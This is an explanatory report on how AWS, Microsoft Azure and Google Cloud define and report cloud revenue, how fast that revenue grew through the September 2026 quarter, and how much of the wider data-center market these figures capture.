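# Revenue growth of the three largest public clouds, and their share of the data-center market

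## What do cloud companies sell, and who else runs data centers?

Cloud companies run computers and rent them out over the internet. Customers pay for services such as servers, databases and AI models. The three largest clouds are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Many AI companies train and run their models on rented machines, so economists and investors often use the revenue of these three to gauge how much AI adds to the economy. But a great deal of computing happens elsewhere, on smaller clouds and in data centers that many companies run for their own use without billing anyone for it.

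### Data centers and AI servers

A data center is a building that houses servers and the equipment that keeps them running. Servers are computers that process or store data for other computers, and operators mount them in metal cabinets called racks. *Energy demand from AI*, by the International Energy Agency (IEA), attributes about 60% of a modern data center's electricity use to servers, about 5% to separate storage systems and up to 5% to networking equipment. Cooling uses around 7% at an efficient large site and more than 30% at a poorly designed corporate one. Batteries and backup generators supply power during outages. The IEA's *Understanding the energy-AI nexus* estimates that a conventional data center draws around 10 to 25 megawatts.

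Ordinary servers rely on central processing units (CPUs), general-purpose chips that suit work such as running a website or searching a database. AI models require huge numbers of simple multiplications, most of which can run at the same time, so AI chips have thousands of small cores. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), a market Nvidia dominates. Google designs its own alternative, the tensor processing unit (TPU). These chips outperform CPUs on such work by several orders of magnitude, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), by Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga.

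They also priced a typical AI machine of 2025, Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs that takes up less than a square meter of floor. The rack costs about $3.0 million, and housing it costs roughly another $1.5 million, including about $530,000 for electrical systems, $380,000 for liquid cooling and ventilation, and only $120,000 for land.

Most of the extra building cost comes from how much power these machines draw in a small space. The power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025, and the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects a further fourfold rise by 2027. A single rack the size of a large refrigerator could then have the same peak demand as 65 households. Older data centers can't simply swap in such racks, because neither their wiring nor their cooling could handle them.

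### Renting by the hour and by contract

A customer who rents a server usually gets only part of a machine. Software divides one physical server into several virtual ones that behave like separate computers, and the customer orders as many as needed from a web page. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the standard definition. Under it, a service is cloud computing only if customers can serve themselves over a network and scale up or down quickly, and if the provider pools its machines among many customers and meters what each of them uses.

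Metering lets cloud companies charge for very short periods. AWS rents out a small virtual server with two virtual processors for about ten cents an hour and bills by the second. *Amazon EC2 billing and purchasing options*, AWS's guide to its server-rental service, lists the alternatives to this "on-demand" price. Customers pay less if they commit to a level of use for one or three years, or if they use spare capacity and accept interruptions. They can also rent a physical machine that no other customer shares.

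AI servers cost far more, and AWS sells guaranteed access to them as prepaid reservations. From July 2026, a server with eight H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022, cost $41.53 an hour in most US locations, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*. A server with eight of the newer B200 chips cost $98.84 an hour, and the 72-GPU rack cost $761.90. In AWS's billing example, a customer who reserves four H100 servers for 48 hours in March 2025 pays $6,041 for 192 server-hours at $31.46 each, plus $347 for a commercial operating system. At the July 2026 rate, the same reservation would cost about $7,970 before the operating system, roughly a third more. Part of the increase comes from a price rise of about 20% on July 1, the second that year according to Converge Digest's *AWS Raises EC2 Prices by About 20% for AI GPU Reservations* (2026).

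List prices are a poor guide to what large customers pay. Big companies negotiate contracts that typically set a minimum annual spend in return for dedicated capacity, support and a discount, and the terms usually stay private. Some evidence of the gap comes from October 2026, when an index of actual deals at specialist AI clouds put an H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate across 34 providers was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). The two samples differ, so discounts don't explain the whole gap. AWS's list price worked out at $5.19 per chip per hour.

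Customers often can't rent the newest chips by the hour. Renting a B300, the successor to the B200, requires a two-year commitment with 25 to 30% paid up front, Aran Khanna said in an interview in *Cloud cost management gets insurance backing in the AI era* (Stevens, 2026). Khanna runs Archera, which insures customers against commitments they don't use, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. But Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has also described tight supply. AWS had sold most of its large committed capacity through 2027 and allocated part of 2028, while reserving some capacity for on-demand customers, according to InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026).

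### From raw machines to finished software

Cloud companies sell computing in layers, and customers have less to manage at each higher layer. Mell and Grance distinguished infrastructure, platforms and software "as a service". Access to AI models has since become a separate product.

| Layer | What the customer gets | What the customer still manages | Usual way of charging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw computing (infrastructure as a service) | Processing power, storage and networks | Operating system, stored data and programs | By the second or hour, or by contract |
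| Development platform (platform as a service) | A ready environment for the customer's own programs | The programs and some settings | By use |
| AI model | A model's responses to requests from the customer's software | The requests and the software around them | Per million tokens |
| Finished software (software as a service) | A working application, such as email or a chatbot | A few user settings | Monthly or annual fee per user |

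A token is a fragment of text, on average a little shorter than an English word. A company that builds a customer-service tool on someone else's model pays per token, so its bill depends on how much text goes in and comes out, and it doesn't need to know which chips run the model.

Research firms that estimate the market's size each quarter mostly count rented computing, storage and development platforms, and some also count hosted private clouds. They call this market cloud infrastructure services. Cloud companies use different definitions when they report their own cloud revenue, and some include finished software.

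Different companies can also sell different layers. OpenAI and Anthropic have bought much of their computing from cloud providers and sell access to their models by the token. A software firm can buy those tokens and charge its own customers a monthly fee. The same hour of GPU time then contributes to the revenue of three businesses, so adding up their sales would count it three times.

### Who runs data centers

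A **public cloud** rents computing to any paying customer from its own data centers. AWS is the largest. A bank, a university and a two-person startup can all run programs in the same building, possibly on the same server.

A **specialist AI cloud**, or "neocloud", also rents to outside customers but mainly rents out AI chips. CoreWeave took in $3.66 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 168% more than a year earlier, according to Dina (2026), in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*. The company depends far more on long contracts than on hourly rental. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* gives an average contract length of five years, up from four, and a backlog (contracted revenue not yet earned) of $66.8 billion at the end of 2025.

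A **private cloud** serves a single organization. Its machines form a shared pool, much as in a public cloud, but the users are the organization's own teams and products. Meta runs one of the largest, mainly for its own applications, including Facebook and Instagram. Under Mell and Grance's definition, a private cloud may be on or off the organization's premises, and an outside firm may own or operate it. That firm earns a fee, but a company that runs its own private cloud usually earns no rental revenue from it.

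A **colocation** company, such as Equinix, provides space, power and cooling for servers that its tenants own. Its revenue comes from what tenants pay to use the building, regardless of what their servers are doing.

**On-premises** computing takes place in an organization's own data center or server room. A typical example is a hospital that keeps patient records on machines in its basement. CRN's *Data Center Market Share Face-Off* notes that these organizations usually control everything from hardware to maintenance.

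These types overlap because some describe who uses the computers and others describe who owns the building. The hospital could run a private cloud on its basement machines, and would still have one if it moved them to Equinix. The term "hyperscale operator" also overlaps with these types. It means a company that runs very large data centers for cloud or internet services, such as Meta or any of the three largest clouds. Hyperscale operators lease many of their data centers, so the same building can appear as colocation in one count and as hyperscale in another.

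### The same rack, rented out or kept

Suppose AWS and Meta each buy one of the 72-GPU racks for $3.0 million. AWS offers its rack at $761.90 an hour. If customers reserve it for every hour of the year, AWS takes in about $6.7 million, all of it cloud revenue.

Meta uses its rack to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Nobody pays Meta for that computing. Meta records the purchase as capital expenditure, meaning spending on long-lived assets. It records the running costs, which Carpinelli and colleagues put at about $190,000 a year for such a rack, as expenses. If the rack makes the advertisements more effective, Meta's advertising revenue rises, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the increase came from one rack.

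Both racks may do the same number of calculations and use the same amount of electricity, but a count of cloud revenue would include $6.7 million for the AWS rack and nothing for Meta's. If Meta housed its rack in an Equinix building, the statistics would include some revenue, but only for space, power and cooling. If Meta instead switched off its own rack and rented the AWS one after an earlier customer left, cloud revenue would stay the same even though one fewer rack was running.

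Carpinelli and colleagues had this kind of unbilled computing in mind when they explained, in January 2026, how AI shows up in US gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what the economy produces. They started with the easily visible part, cloud revenue. They added up the companies' reported figures and found that the three largest clouds had earned about $350 billion over four quarters, with revenue still growing at rates well above 20% a year. They also cited the research firm Omdia's figure that the three held about 65% of the public cloud.

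But they wrote that this revenue represents "by no means the majority" of the total data-center market. That market also includes large private clouds, such as those of Apple, Meta and Tesla, and the smaller data centers of other corporations. Many of the private clouds produce AI services that their owners sell to final users. After adding in the smaller public clouds, they concluded that the volume of computing and AI services that may affect GDP is probably much larger than $350 billion.

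## What do Amazon, Microsoft and Google count as cloud revenue?

The $350 billion total adds one revenue line from each company's accounts, but those lines cover different things. AWS revenue comes mostly from renting out computing. Google Cloud revenue includes office software and, since 2026, sales of whole machines. Microsoft publishes several overlapping totals, and swapping one for another changes the three-company sum by about $100 billion.

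*AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (Haranas, 2026) compares the companies' results for the quarter to September 2026. Microsoft's two broader revenue totals come from its results release, *FY27 Q1*.

| Reported line | What it covers | Revenue ($ billion) | Operating income ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Rented computing, storage, databases and AI models | 46.0 | 17.8 |
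| Google Cloud | Google Cloud Platform, Workspace office software, acquired businesses, TPU system sales | 30.7 | 11.1 |
| Azure | Rented computing, AI services and virtual desktops | 33.2 | Not disclosed |
| Microsoft Cloud | Azure plus office and other software for businesses | 63.9 | Not disclosed |
| Agents and Infra | Microsoft Cloud plus software licenses, home subscriptions, consulting and support | 76.8 | 40.6 |

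Microsoft's three lines sit inside one another, so adding them up would count Azure three times.

### AWS and Google Cloud

Amazon has reported AWS revenue separately since 2015, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, has done the same for Google Cloud since 2020, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft изменила структуру отчётности и теперь будет сообщать данные об облаке Azure* (2026).

AWS is the simplest case. It is a reporting segment, a part of the business for which Amazon publishes both revenue and operating income (profit before interest and tax). In the September 2026 quarter, it brought in 23% of Amazon's $202 billion revenue and 63% of its $28.1 billion operating income. AWS sells some finished software, including software for call centers, but no office suite comparable to Microsoft's or Google's.

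Google Cloud is a broader segment. Its core is Google Cloud Platform (GCP), which competes directly with AWS and Azure, but it also includes Workspace, Google's paid bundle of email, documents and video calls. A law firm that pays for Gmail adds to Google Cloud revenue even if it never rents a server. Alphabet doesn't break out Workspace's revenue. The closest it has come was in October 2026, when Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, told investors that GCP had produced "the vast majority" of the quarter's revenue (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*).

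Google Cloud's revenue also includes sales by companies that Google buys and adds to the segment. The largest is Wiz, a cloud-security firm that Google agreed in 2025 to acquire for $32 billion. Some of the segment's recent growth is therefore revenue that Wiz was already earning before the acquisition.

### Machines that Google sells

Google rents its TPU chips to customers through its cloud, and now also sells complete TPU systems that customers can install in their own data centers. Kurian described such a system as hardware, software and optical networking assembled into one product. Google Cloud's revenue first included TPU sales to outside companies in the quarter to June 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*.

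In the next quarter, Kurian called TPU system sales "a meaningful contributor" to growth and said growth without them was "very, very strong", but Haranas's account of the call gives no dollar amount for either part. His remarks therefore don't show how much of Google Cloud's $15.5 billion year-over-year revenue increase came from renting out computing and how much came from selling machines.

The difference matters because selling a machine and renting it out produce very different revenue. TPU system prices are private, so this example uses the Nvidia rack that costs about $3.0 million. Renting out the rack at AWS's list price brings in up to $6.7 million a year, while selling it brings in $3.0 million once, around the time of delivery. If Google sold 1,000 machines at that price in one quarter and none in the next, its cloud revenue would rise by $3 billion and then fall by $3 billion,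 even though the customers' machines kept running.

A TPU system in a bank's own building is also on-premises computing. The bank runs it and pays for the electricity, but Google Cloud counts the purchase as revenue. Estimates of how much computing Google's data centers supply will therefore be too high if they are based on that revenue.

These sales could become much larger. According to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026), Alphabet's backlog includes $16.8 billion from Crux AI, which Google partly owns. Crux AI is one of the companies through which Google plans to offer TPU systems.

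### Azure and Microsoft Cloud

For years Microsoft published Azure's growth rate but not its revenue, though executives occasionally announced milestones. In mid-2025 they said Azure's revenue for the fiscal year to June was more than $75 billion, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025), a firm that advises Microsoft's customers. A year later, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a call with investors that it had passed $100 billion.

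Microsoft began reporting Azure's quarterly revenue in dollars on September 2, 2026. A presentation attached to its *Form 8-K* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator, gave the figure for each of the previous eight quarters. Microsoft first included the figure in its regular results on October 28, according to *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations* (Bishop, 2026).

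Microsoft narrowed the definition at the same time. It removed GitHub's cloud services and other tools for programmers from Azure, along with an AI security assistant and a group of healthcare products. Azure now covers "cloud and AI consumption-based services and virtual desktop offerings", or roughly what customers pay for by use. On the new definition, Azure earned $72.6 billion in the year to June 2025, compared with the "more than $75 billion" that executives had announced, so the removed products had brought in at least $2.4 billion, or about 3%. Growth in the June 2026 quarter was 42% on the new definition instead of 43% on the old one.

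Microsoft Cloud is a much larger total. It adds two groups of business software to Azure:

- **Microsoft 365 commercial cloud** is mainly subscriptions to Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams for organizations. It now also includes GitHub and the AI assistant Copilot.
- **Industry solutions cloud** covers Dynamics 365, which companies use for accounting and customer records, as well as LinkedIn's recruiting and sales tools and the healthcare products that used to be in Azure.

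In the year to June 2026, Microsoft Cloud brought in $214.4 billion, of which $101.9 billion came from Azure. At least $91 billion of the remaining $112.5 billion came from Microsoft 365 for organizations. A company that buys Microsoft 365 for 10,000 office workers can therefore add a lot to Microsoft Cloud revenue without using Azure.

These subscriptions depend on data centers, because Microsoft stores the documents, runs the email servers, and uses AI chips for Copilot. But customers are also paying for the software, and Microsoft doesn't publish how much computing a subscription uses.

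### The $40.6 billion is not Azure's profit

The September filing also replaced Microsoft's three reporting segments with two. One, Devices and Consumer, covers Windows on personal computers, Xbox and advertising. The other, Agents and Infra, covers Microsoft Cloud, including Azure, and several other businesses. The largest of those other businesses is licenses for software that customers run on their own computers, such as Windows Server. Together with similar licenses for office software, it brought in $37.3 billion in the year to June 2026. Consulting and support brought in another $8.3 billion.

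Microsoft's Agents and Infra segment had operating income of $40.6 billion in the September 2026 quarter. In his comparison of the three clouds, Haranas listed that amount next to Azure's name, then explained further down that it covers the whole segment and that Microsoft doesn't report Azure's share separately. A reader who sees only the list would take the amount as Azure's operating income, which is impossible because Azure's revenue that quarter was $33.2 billion.

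The segment's margin is also a poor guide to Azure's. Operating income was 53% of revenue for Agents and Infra, compared with 39% for AWS and 36% for Google Cloud. Software licenses probably explain much of the difference, since customers who run Windows Server on their own machines pay for the hardware themselves. If Azure's margin matched AWS's, its operating income would be about $13 billion, less than a third of the segment's. Microsoft still does not disclose Azure's actual profitability, according to eWeek's *Microsoft to Report Azure Revenue Quarterly, but Margins Remain Undisclosed*.

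### Rebuilding the $350 billion

When Carpinelli and colleagues added up revenue for the three largest clouds in January 2026, Microsoft hadn't yet published Azure's quarterly revenue, so they used Microsoft Cloud instead and noted this under their chart. With Microsoft's restated figures, the sum can now be redone using Azure alone.

Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q1* and *Earnings Release FY26 Q4* provide most of the Microsoft Cloud figures, and its September filing provides most of the Azure figures. The figures for the latest quarter come from the October results.

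| Quarter to | Microsoft Cloud ($ billion) | Azure alone ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 40.9 | 17.3 |
| March 2025 | 42.4 | 18.5 |
| June 2025 | 46.7 | 20.7 |
| September 2025 | 49.1 | 22.4 |
| **Four quarters to September 2025** | **179.1** | **79.0** |
| December 2025 | 51.5 | 24.1 |
| March 2026 | 54.5 | 26.0 |
| June 2026 | 59.3 | 29.4 |
| September 2026 | 63.9 | 33.2 |
| **Four quarters to September 2026** | **229.2** | **112.7** |

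(The first Azure total is 79.0 rather than 78.9 because of rounding.)

Subtracting Microsoft Cloud's $179 billion from the $350 billion total leaves about $171 billion for AWS and Google Cloud together. Adding Azure's $79 billion to that gives a total of about $250 billion. The $171 billion and $250 billion figures are only as precise as the rounded $350 billion, but the $100 billion gap between the two totals doesn't depend on the rounding because it is Microsoft Cloud's revenue minus Azure's.

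Revenue from the September 2025 quarter shows that the $350 billion total must include Microsoft Cloud, not just Azure. AWS earned $33.0 billion and Google Cloud $15.2 billion. Adding Azure's $22.4 billion gives $70.6 billion, or $282 billion over four such quarters. The actual four-quarter total must be lower because revenue had been rising. Adding Microsoft Cloud instead of Azure gives $97.3 billion, or $389 billion over four such quarters, so an actual total of around $350 billion is plausible for growing businesses.

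### Which total goes with the 65% share?

Carpinelli and colleagues first applied the research firm Omdia's 65% figure to AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud Platform. They later applied it to the $350 billion, which also includes Microsoft's and Google's office software. Because of this mismatch, the two numbers can't be combined to give a reliable estimate of the size of the whole market.

Dividing $350 billion by 65% gives a public-cloud market of about $540 billion, of which the smaller clouds would have earned $190 billion. Starting from $250 billion gives a market of about $385 billion, with $135 billion for the smaller clouds. Using the larger figure therefore adds more than $50 billion to the apparent revenue of companies such as Oracle and CoreWeave, although the extra $100 billion came from Microsoft's software.

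If Outlook subscriptions count as cloud revenue for Microsoft, then the market used to calculate the three companies' share has to include the online software of Salesforce, SAP, Adobe and thousands of other firms. Their share of that larger market could be well below 65%.

A typical market count for Microsoft is close to Azure's revenue alone. Another research firm, Synergy Research Group, put spending on cloud infrastructure services at $168 billion in the September 2026 quarter and Microsoft's share at 19%, according to Haranas. That share is about $32 billion, slightly below Azure's reported $33.2 billion and half of Microsoft Cloud's $63.9 billion. Google's 16% share is about $27 billion, nearly $4 billion less than Google Cloud reported. Workspace, and perhaps TPU system sales, could account for the difference.

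Even $250 billion is a little too high to pair with a 65% combined share for AWS, Azure and GCP, because it still includes Workspace revenue, but it is much closer than $350 billion.

### The four quarters to September 2026

AWS and Google Cloud have grown a great deal since the Bank of Italy calculation. AWS's revenue was $42.2 billion in the June 2026 quarter and $46.0 billion in the September quarter, while Google Cloud's was $24.8 billion and $30.7 billion. Their combined revenue for the two quarters was about $144 billion.

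For the two quarters before that, assuming steady growth between September 2025 and June 2026 gives estimated revenue of about $75 billion for AWS and $39 billion for Google Cloud. This brings their estimated combined revenue for the full year to about $257 billion.

| Four quarters to | AWS and Google Cloud ($ billion) | Total with Microsoft Cloud ($ billion) | Total with Azure only ($ billion) |
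|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | about 171 | about 350 | about 250 |
| September 2026 | about 257 | about 485 | about 370 |

If revenue rose every quarter, the revenue in each missing quarter must lie between the figures for the quarters on either side, so the 2026 totals can be off by at most about $20 billion. The $116 billion gap between the totals again comes entirely from Microsoft's figures.

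The choice of revenue line also affects the growth rate. Between the two periods, Microsoft Cloud grew by 28% and Azure by 43%, because Microsoft Cloud includes office subscriptions, which are growing more slowly than rented computing. Comparing $350 billion for 2025 with $370 billion for 2026 would understate the three clouds' growth, because the two totals use different definitions.

### AI revenue and the parents' own computing

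None of the three companies publishes a full split of its cloud revenue between AI and other services. Carpinelli and colleagues thought in January 2026 that conventional services, such as hosting websites and managing databases, probably still made up most of the revenue.

Microsoft reported that Azure grew 33% in the quarter to March 2025, with AI services contributing 16 of those percentage points. On the restated figures, AI services accounted for roughly $2.2 billion of a $4.6 billion increase. This shows how much AI revenue grew over the year, but not how large it was at the start. By October 2025, Microsoft had stopped publishing AI's contribution to Azure's growth, according to Directions on Microsoft.

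Fully separating AI revenue from other cloud revenue would require some arbitrary choices. Kurian gave the example of a customer who builds an AI agent on Google Cloud. The agent calls an AI model, but it also needs ordinary computing to carry out its tasks, storage for its memories and a database. Google could count only the model as AI revenue, or everything the agent uses, and the second figure might be several times the first.

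Cloud revenue also leaves out the computing that each parent company does for itself. Microsoft's accounts show this fairly clearly, because the revenue from its eight product lines, from Azure to Xbox, adds up exactly to the $331.8 billion it earned from outside customers in the year to June 2026. If Azure's revenue included charges to Xbox or Bing, the total would be higher. None of the three companies discloses how much of its computing goes to its own products, such as Google Search or Amazon's online store.

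## How fast have their cloud revenues grown?

In the quarter to September 2026, the three largest clouds had about $110 billion in revenue, up 56% from $71 billion a year earlier. Growth slowed sharply in 2022 and 2023 and has sped up since. AWS, the largest of the three, was growing at about 12% a year in mid-2023 and at 39% in the latest quarter.

### Early growth and the slowdown of 2022 and 2023

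Published revenue figures go back to 2013 for AWS, which Amazon launched in 2006, and to 2017 for Google Cloud. Azure's revenue in dollars is missing for most of these years, so the table gives only its growth rate. The annual figures come from the companies' accounts. Microsoft's fiscal year ends in June, so its 2025 figures cover July 2024 to June 2025.

| Year | AWS revenue ($ billion) | AWS growth | Google Cloud revenue ($ billion) | Google Cloud growth | Azure growth (year to June) |
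|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 3.1 | | | | |
| 2014 | 4.6 | 49% | | | |
| 2015 | 7.9 | 70% | | | |
| 2016 | 12.2 | 55% | | | |
| 2017 | 17.5 | 43% | 4.1 | | |
| 2018 | 25.7 | 47% | 5.8 | 44% | 91% |
| 2019 | 35.0 | 37% | 8.9 | 53% | 72% |
| 2020 | 45.4 | 30% | 13.1 | 46% | 56% |
| 2021 | 62.2 | 37% | 19.2 | 47% | 50% |
| 2022 | 80.1 | 29% | 26.3 | 37% | 45% |
| 2023 | 90.8 | 13% | 33.1 | 26% | 29% |
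| 2024 | 107.6 | 19% | 43.2 | 31% | 30% |
| 2025 | 128.7 | 20% | 58.7 | 36% | 34% |

AWS's revenue rose 20-fold between 2013 and 2021. Its growth rate fell over most of that time, from 70% in 2015 to 30% in 2020, but only because the business was getting larger. AWS added $3.2 billion of revenue in 2015 and $10.3 billion in 2020.

The slowdown that followed was different, at least for AWS, which added $17.9 billion in revenue in 2022 but only $10.7 billion in 2023, as many customers cut back on computing they didn't need. Google Cloud's growth rate also fell, from 37% to 26%, but mostly because it was measured against a larger base. It added nearly as much revenue in 2023 ($6.8 billion) as in 2022 ($7.1 billion). Azure's growth fell from 45% to 29%, but the same comparison isn't possible without dollar figures for those years.

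Growth slowed across the whole market too. It was "only" 17% in the September 2023 quarter, according to Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, cited in CRN's *Global Cloud Market Share Q4 2025; Google Grows, AWS’ Lead Narrows*.

### The acceleration since 2023

Growth recovered gradually in 2024 and much faster from late 2025. The quarterly figures show the change better than the annual ones.

| Quarter to | AWS ($ billion) | Growth | Azure ($ billion) | Growth | Google Cloud ($ billion) | Growth |
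|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 29.3 | 17% | 18.5 | 33%* | 12.3 | 28% |
| June 2025 | 30.9 | 17% | 20.7 | 39%* | 13.6 | 32% |
| September 2025 | 33.0 | 20% | 22.4 | 39% | 15.2 | 34% |
| December 2025 | 35.6 | 24% | 24.1 | 39% | 17.7 | 48% |
| March 2026 | 37.6 | 28% | 26.0 | 41% | about 21† | |
| June 2026 | 42.2 | 37% | 29.4 | 42% | 24.8 | 82% |
| September 2026 | 46.0 | 39% | 33.2 | 48% | 30.7 | 103% |

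\* These growth rates use Microsoft's older, wider definition of Azure, because its restated revenue starts in July 2024, too late to calculate growth for these periods. The Azure rates for September 2025 to March 2026 are based on rounded revenue and could be off by a percentage point.

† An estimate that assumes steady growth between the quarters on either side.

AWS's growth rate has risen for six quarters in a row. When it reached 20.2% in the September 2025 quarter, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called it a pace "we haven't seen since 2022", according to Prosper Show's *Amazon Posts Third Quarter Sales Jump* (2025). The largest increase was in the June 2026 quarter, from 28% to 37%, which Amazon (2026) described as AWS's fastest growth in 18 quarters.

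AWS's revenue grew 39.3% in the September 2026 quarter, its fastest rate in nearly five years (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). It had last grown that fast in the December 2021 quarter, when revenue rose about $5 billion from a year earlier to $17.8 billion. In the September 2026 quarter, almost the same percentage growth added $13 billion.

Azure's growth stayed around 40% for four quarters and then rose to 48%, above the 44 to 45% that Microsoft had told investors to expect, according to ServerNews. Google Cloud's growth rate changed the most, tripling in a year from 34% to 103%, although the latest figure includes sales of whole TPU systems as well as rented computing.

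### Ranking the three in the latest quarter

AWS is still the largest of the three by a wide margin, but Google Cloud leads on most measures of growth.

| | AWS | Azure | Google Cloud | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, September 2026 quarter ($ billion) | 46.0 | 33.2 | 30.7 | 109.9 |
| Revenue a year earlier ($ billion) | 33.0 | 22.4 | 15.2 | 70.6 |
| Revenue added over the year ($ billion) | 13.0 | 10.8 | 15.5 | 39.3 |
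| Growth over the year | 39% | 48% | 103% | 56% |
| Growth over the year, June 2026 quarter | 37% | 42% | 82% | 48% |
| Growth since the previous quarter | 9% | 13% | 24% | 14% |
| Doubling time at the latest yearly rate | 2.1 years | 1.8 years | 1.0 year | 1.6 years |

Google Cloud grew fastest in percentage terms, followed by Azure and then AWS. Google Cloud also added the most dollars, but AWS came second because its 39% growth was on a larger base than Azure's 48%. Google Cloud's lead in dollars is new. In the June quarter, AWS and Google Cloud each added a little over $11 billion, and Azure added just under $9 billion.

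The combined growth rate of 56% is an average weighted by each cloud's revenue a year earlier. Google Cloud had only about a fifth of the three clouds' total revenue then, but it accounted for 22 of the 56 percentage points. AWS and Azure together grew by 43%.

Revenue that grows by a fraction *g* each year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, where ln is the natural logarithm. For AWS, *g* is 0.39, so revenue would double in 0.693 / 0.329, or about 2.1 years. At its mid-2023 growth rate of 12%, doubling would have taken about six years.

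The formula assumes a constant growth rate, but growth rates have changed. AWS's quarterly revenue took three years to double from $23.1 billion in September 2023, longer than the formula's 2.1 years, because AWS reached its current growth rate only recently. Azure's revenue took a little under two years to double, having passed half its latest level in late 2024, and Google Cloud's took about a year. Both roughly match the formula.

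### What distorts the comparison

AWS started with more revenue than Google Cloud, so it needs about $330 million of extra quarterly revenue to grow by one percentage point, while Google Cloud needs about $150 million. If AWS had added $15.5 billion, as Google Cloud did, it would have grown by 47%, less than half of Google Cloud's rate.

But size doesn't explain the whole gap. In the June 2025 quarter, AWS was about as large as Google Cloud is now and was growing at 17%. Azure reached a similar size a year later and was growing at 42%. Part of that difference is due to timing, since the whole market grew much more slowly in mid-2025 than in 2026. But AWS's growth has since sped up even as it has become larger, which suggests that size isn't the main limit.

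The companies report in dollars, so a weaker dollar raises their reported revenue from customers who pay in other currencies. Microsoft also publishes growth at constant currency, which is calculated using the previous year's exchange rates. In the March 2026 quarter, exchange rates added four points to the growth of Microsoft Cloud, a broader total that includes office software, according to Microsoft's investor figures. The effect on Azure was smaller. On the old definition, Microsoft reported Azure growth of 40%, or 39% at constant currency.

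In the September 2026 quarter, exchange rates took one percentage point off Microsoft Cloud's growth, and Microsoft listed no constant-currency rate for Azure. Amazon gives the effect for the whole company, a loss of $0.9 billion, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026). Its international retail segment grew by 5%, or 8% without currency changes, on a base of $40.9 billion. That gap is large enough to account for essentially all of the $0.9 billion, so exchange rates probably had very little effect on AWS's 39% growth.

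**Fiscal calendars.** Microsoft calls the quarter to September 2026 the first quarter of fiscal 2027, while Amazon and Alphabet call it the third quarter of 2026. Quarterly figures are comparable if the months match, but annual totals are easier to get wrong. In calendar 2025, Azure earned about $85.7 billion, or 67% of AWS's $128.7 billion. Using Azure's fiscal 2026 revenue of $101.9 billion instead raises the share to 79%, because that fiscal year overlaps calendar 2025 by only six months and includes a later half-year of growth.

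Azure is catching up with AWS. Based on matching quarters, its revenue is now 72% of AWS's, up from 58% two years ago, according to ServerNews' *AWS нарастила выручку на 39 %, но ускорили развитие и конкуренты* (2026).

Microsoft's narrower definition of Azure changes its growth rate only slightly. In the year to June 2026, Azure grew by 40% on the new definition (Palacios, 2026, *Microsoft cambia sus cuentas y mostrará por fin los ingresos de Azure*) and by 41% on the old one (Free Press Journal, *Microsoft's Azure Cloud Business Crosses $100 Billion In Annual Revenue*).

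Microsoft's growth ranking depends on which revenue line is used. Haranas (2026), in *AWS Vs. Microsoft Vs. Google Cloud Earnings Q2 2026 Face-Off*, ranked Microsoft last in the June quarter, at 32%. That was the growth rate of Intelligent Cloud, a segment Microsoft has since abolished, which combined Azure with slower-growing server software. Azure alone grew faster than AWS.

Wiz and other acquisitions probably add only modestly to Google Cloud's growth. An acquired business with $1 billion of annual revenue would add about $250 million a quarter, which would raise Google Cloud's growth rate by 1.6 percentage points.

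**Hardware sales.** TPU system sales are harder to adjust for because Alphabet hasn't given a dollar figure, but one can calculate how large they would have to be to change the ranking. There were none a year earlier, so removing them affects only the latest quarter.

| Assumed TPU system sales in the quarter ($ billion) | Google Cloud's growth without them | Revenue added without them ($ billion) |
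|---|---|---|
| 0 | 103% | 15.5 |
| 2.5 | about 86% | 13.0, level with AWS |
| 5 | about 69% | 10.5, just below Azure |
| 8.2 | about 48%, level with Azure | 7.3 |

Google Cloud's lead in percentage growth is therefore fairly safe. TPU systems would have to make up more than a quarter of its revenue to erase that lead, which is hard to reconcile with the "very, very strong" growth that Kurian described without them. Its lead in dollars added is much less secure, since excluding $2.5 billion of hardware revenue would bring it level with AWS.

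From mid-2027, the year-earlier figures will include TPU systems too, so a fall in their sales would then pull down Google Cloud's reported growth.

The run rates in company announcements make this problem worse, because they multiply one quarter's revenue by four. Haranas gives run rates of $184 billion for AWS, $133 billion for Azure and $123 billion for Google Cloud, a total of $440 billion. The three earned about $368 billion in revenue over the previous four quarters. Most of the difference comes from ordinary growth during the year, but Google Cloud's run rate also counts the quarter's TPU system sales four times, as if they would recur every quarter.

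Price rises can increase revenue without any increase in the amount of computing sold. The September 2026 quarter was the first to include AWS's July price rise for AI server reservations. The rise applies to only part of what AWS sells, so its contribution to the 39% growth is unclear.

### Is "well above 20%" still right?

The three clouds have grown at almost the same rate as the market. Synergy estimates that spending on cloud infrastructure services rose by 55% in the year to the September 2026 quarter, compared with 56% for the three combined. The market's growth rate has also risen similarly, from 17% in September 2023 to 30% in December 2025 and 43% in June 2026.

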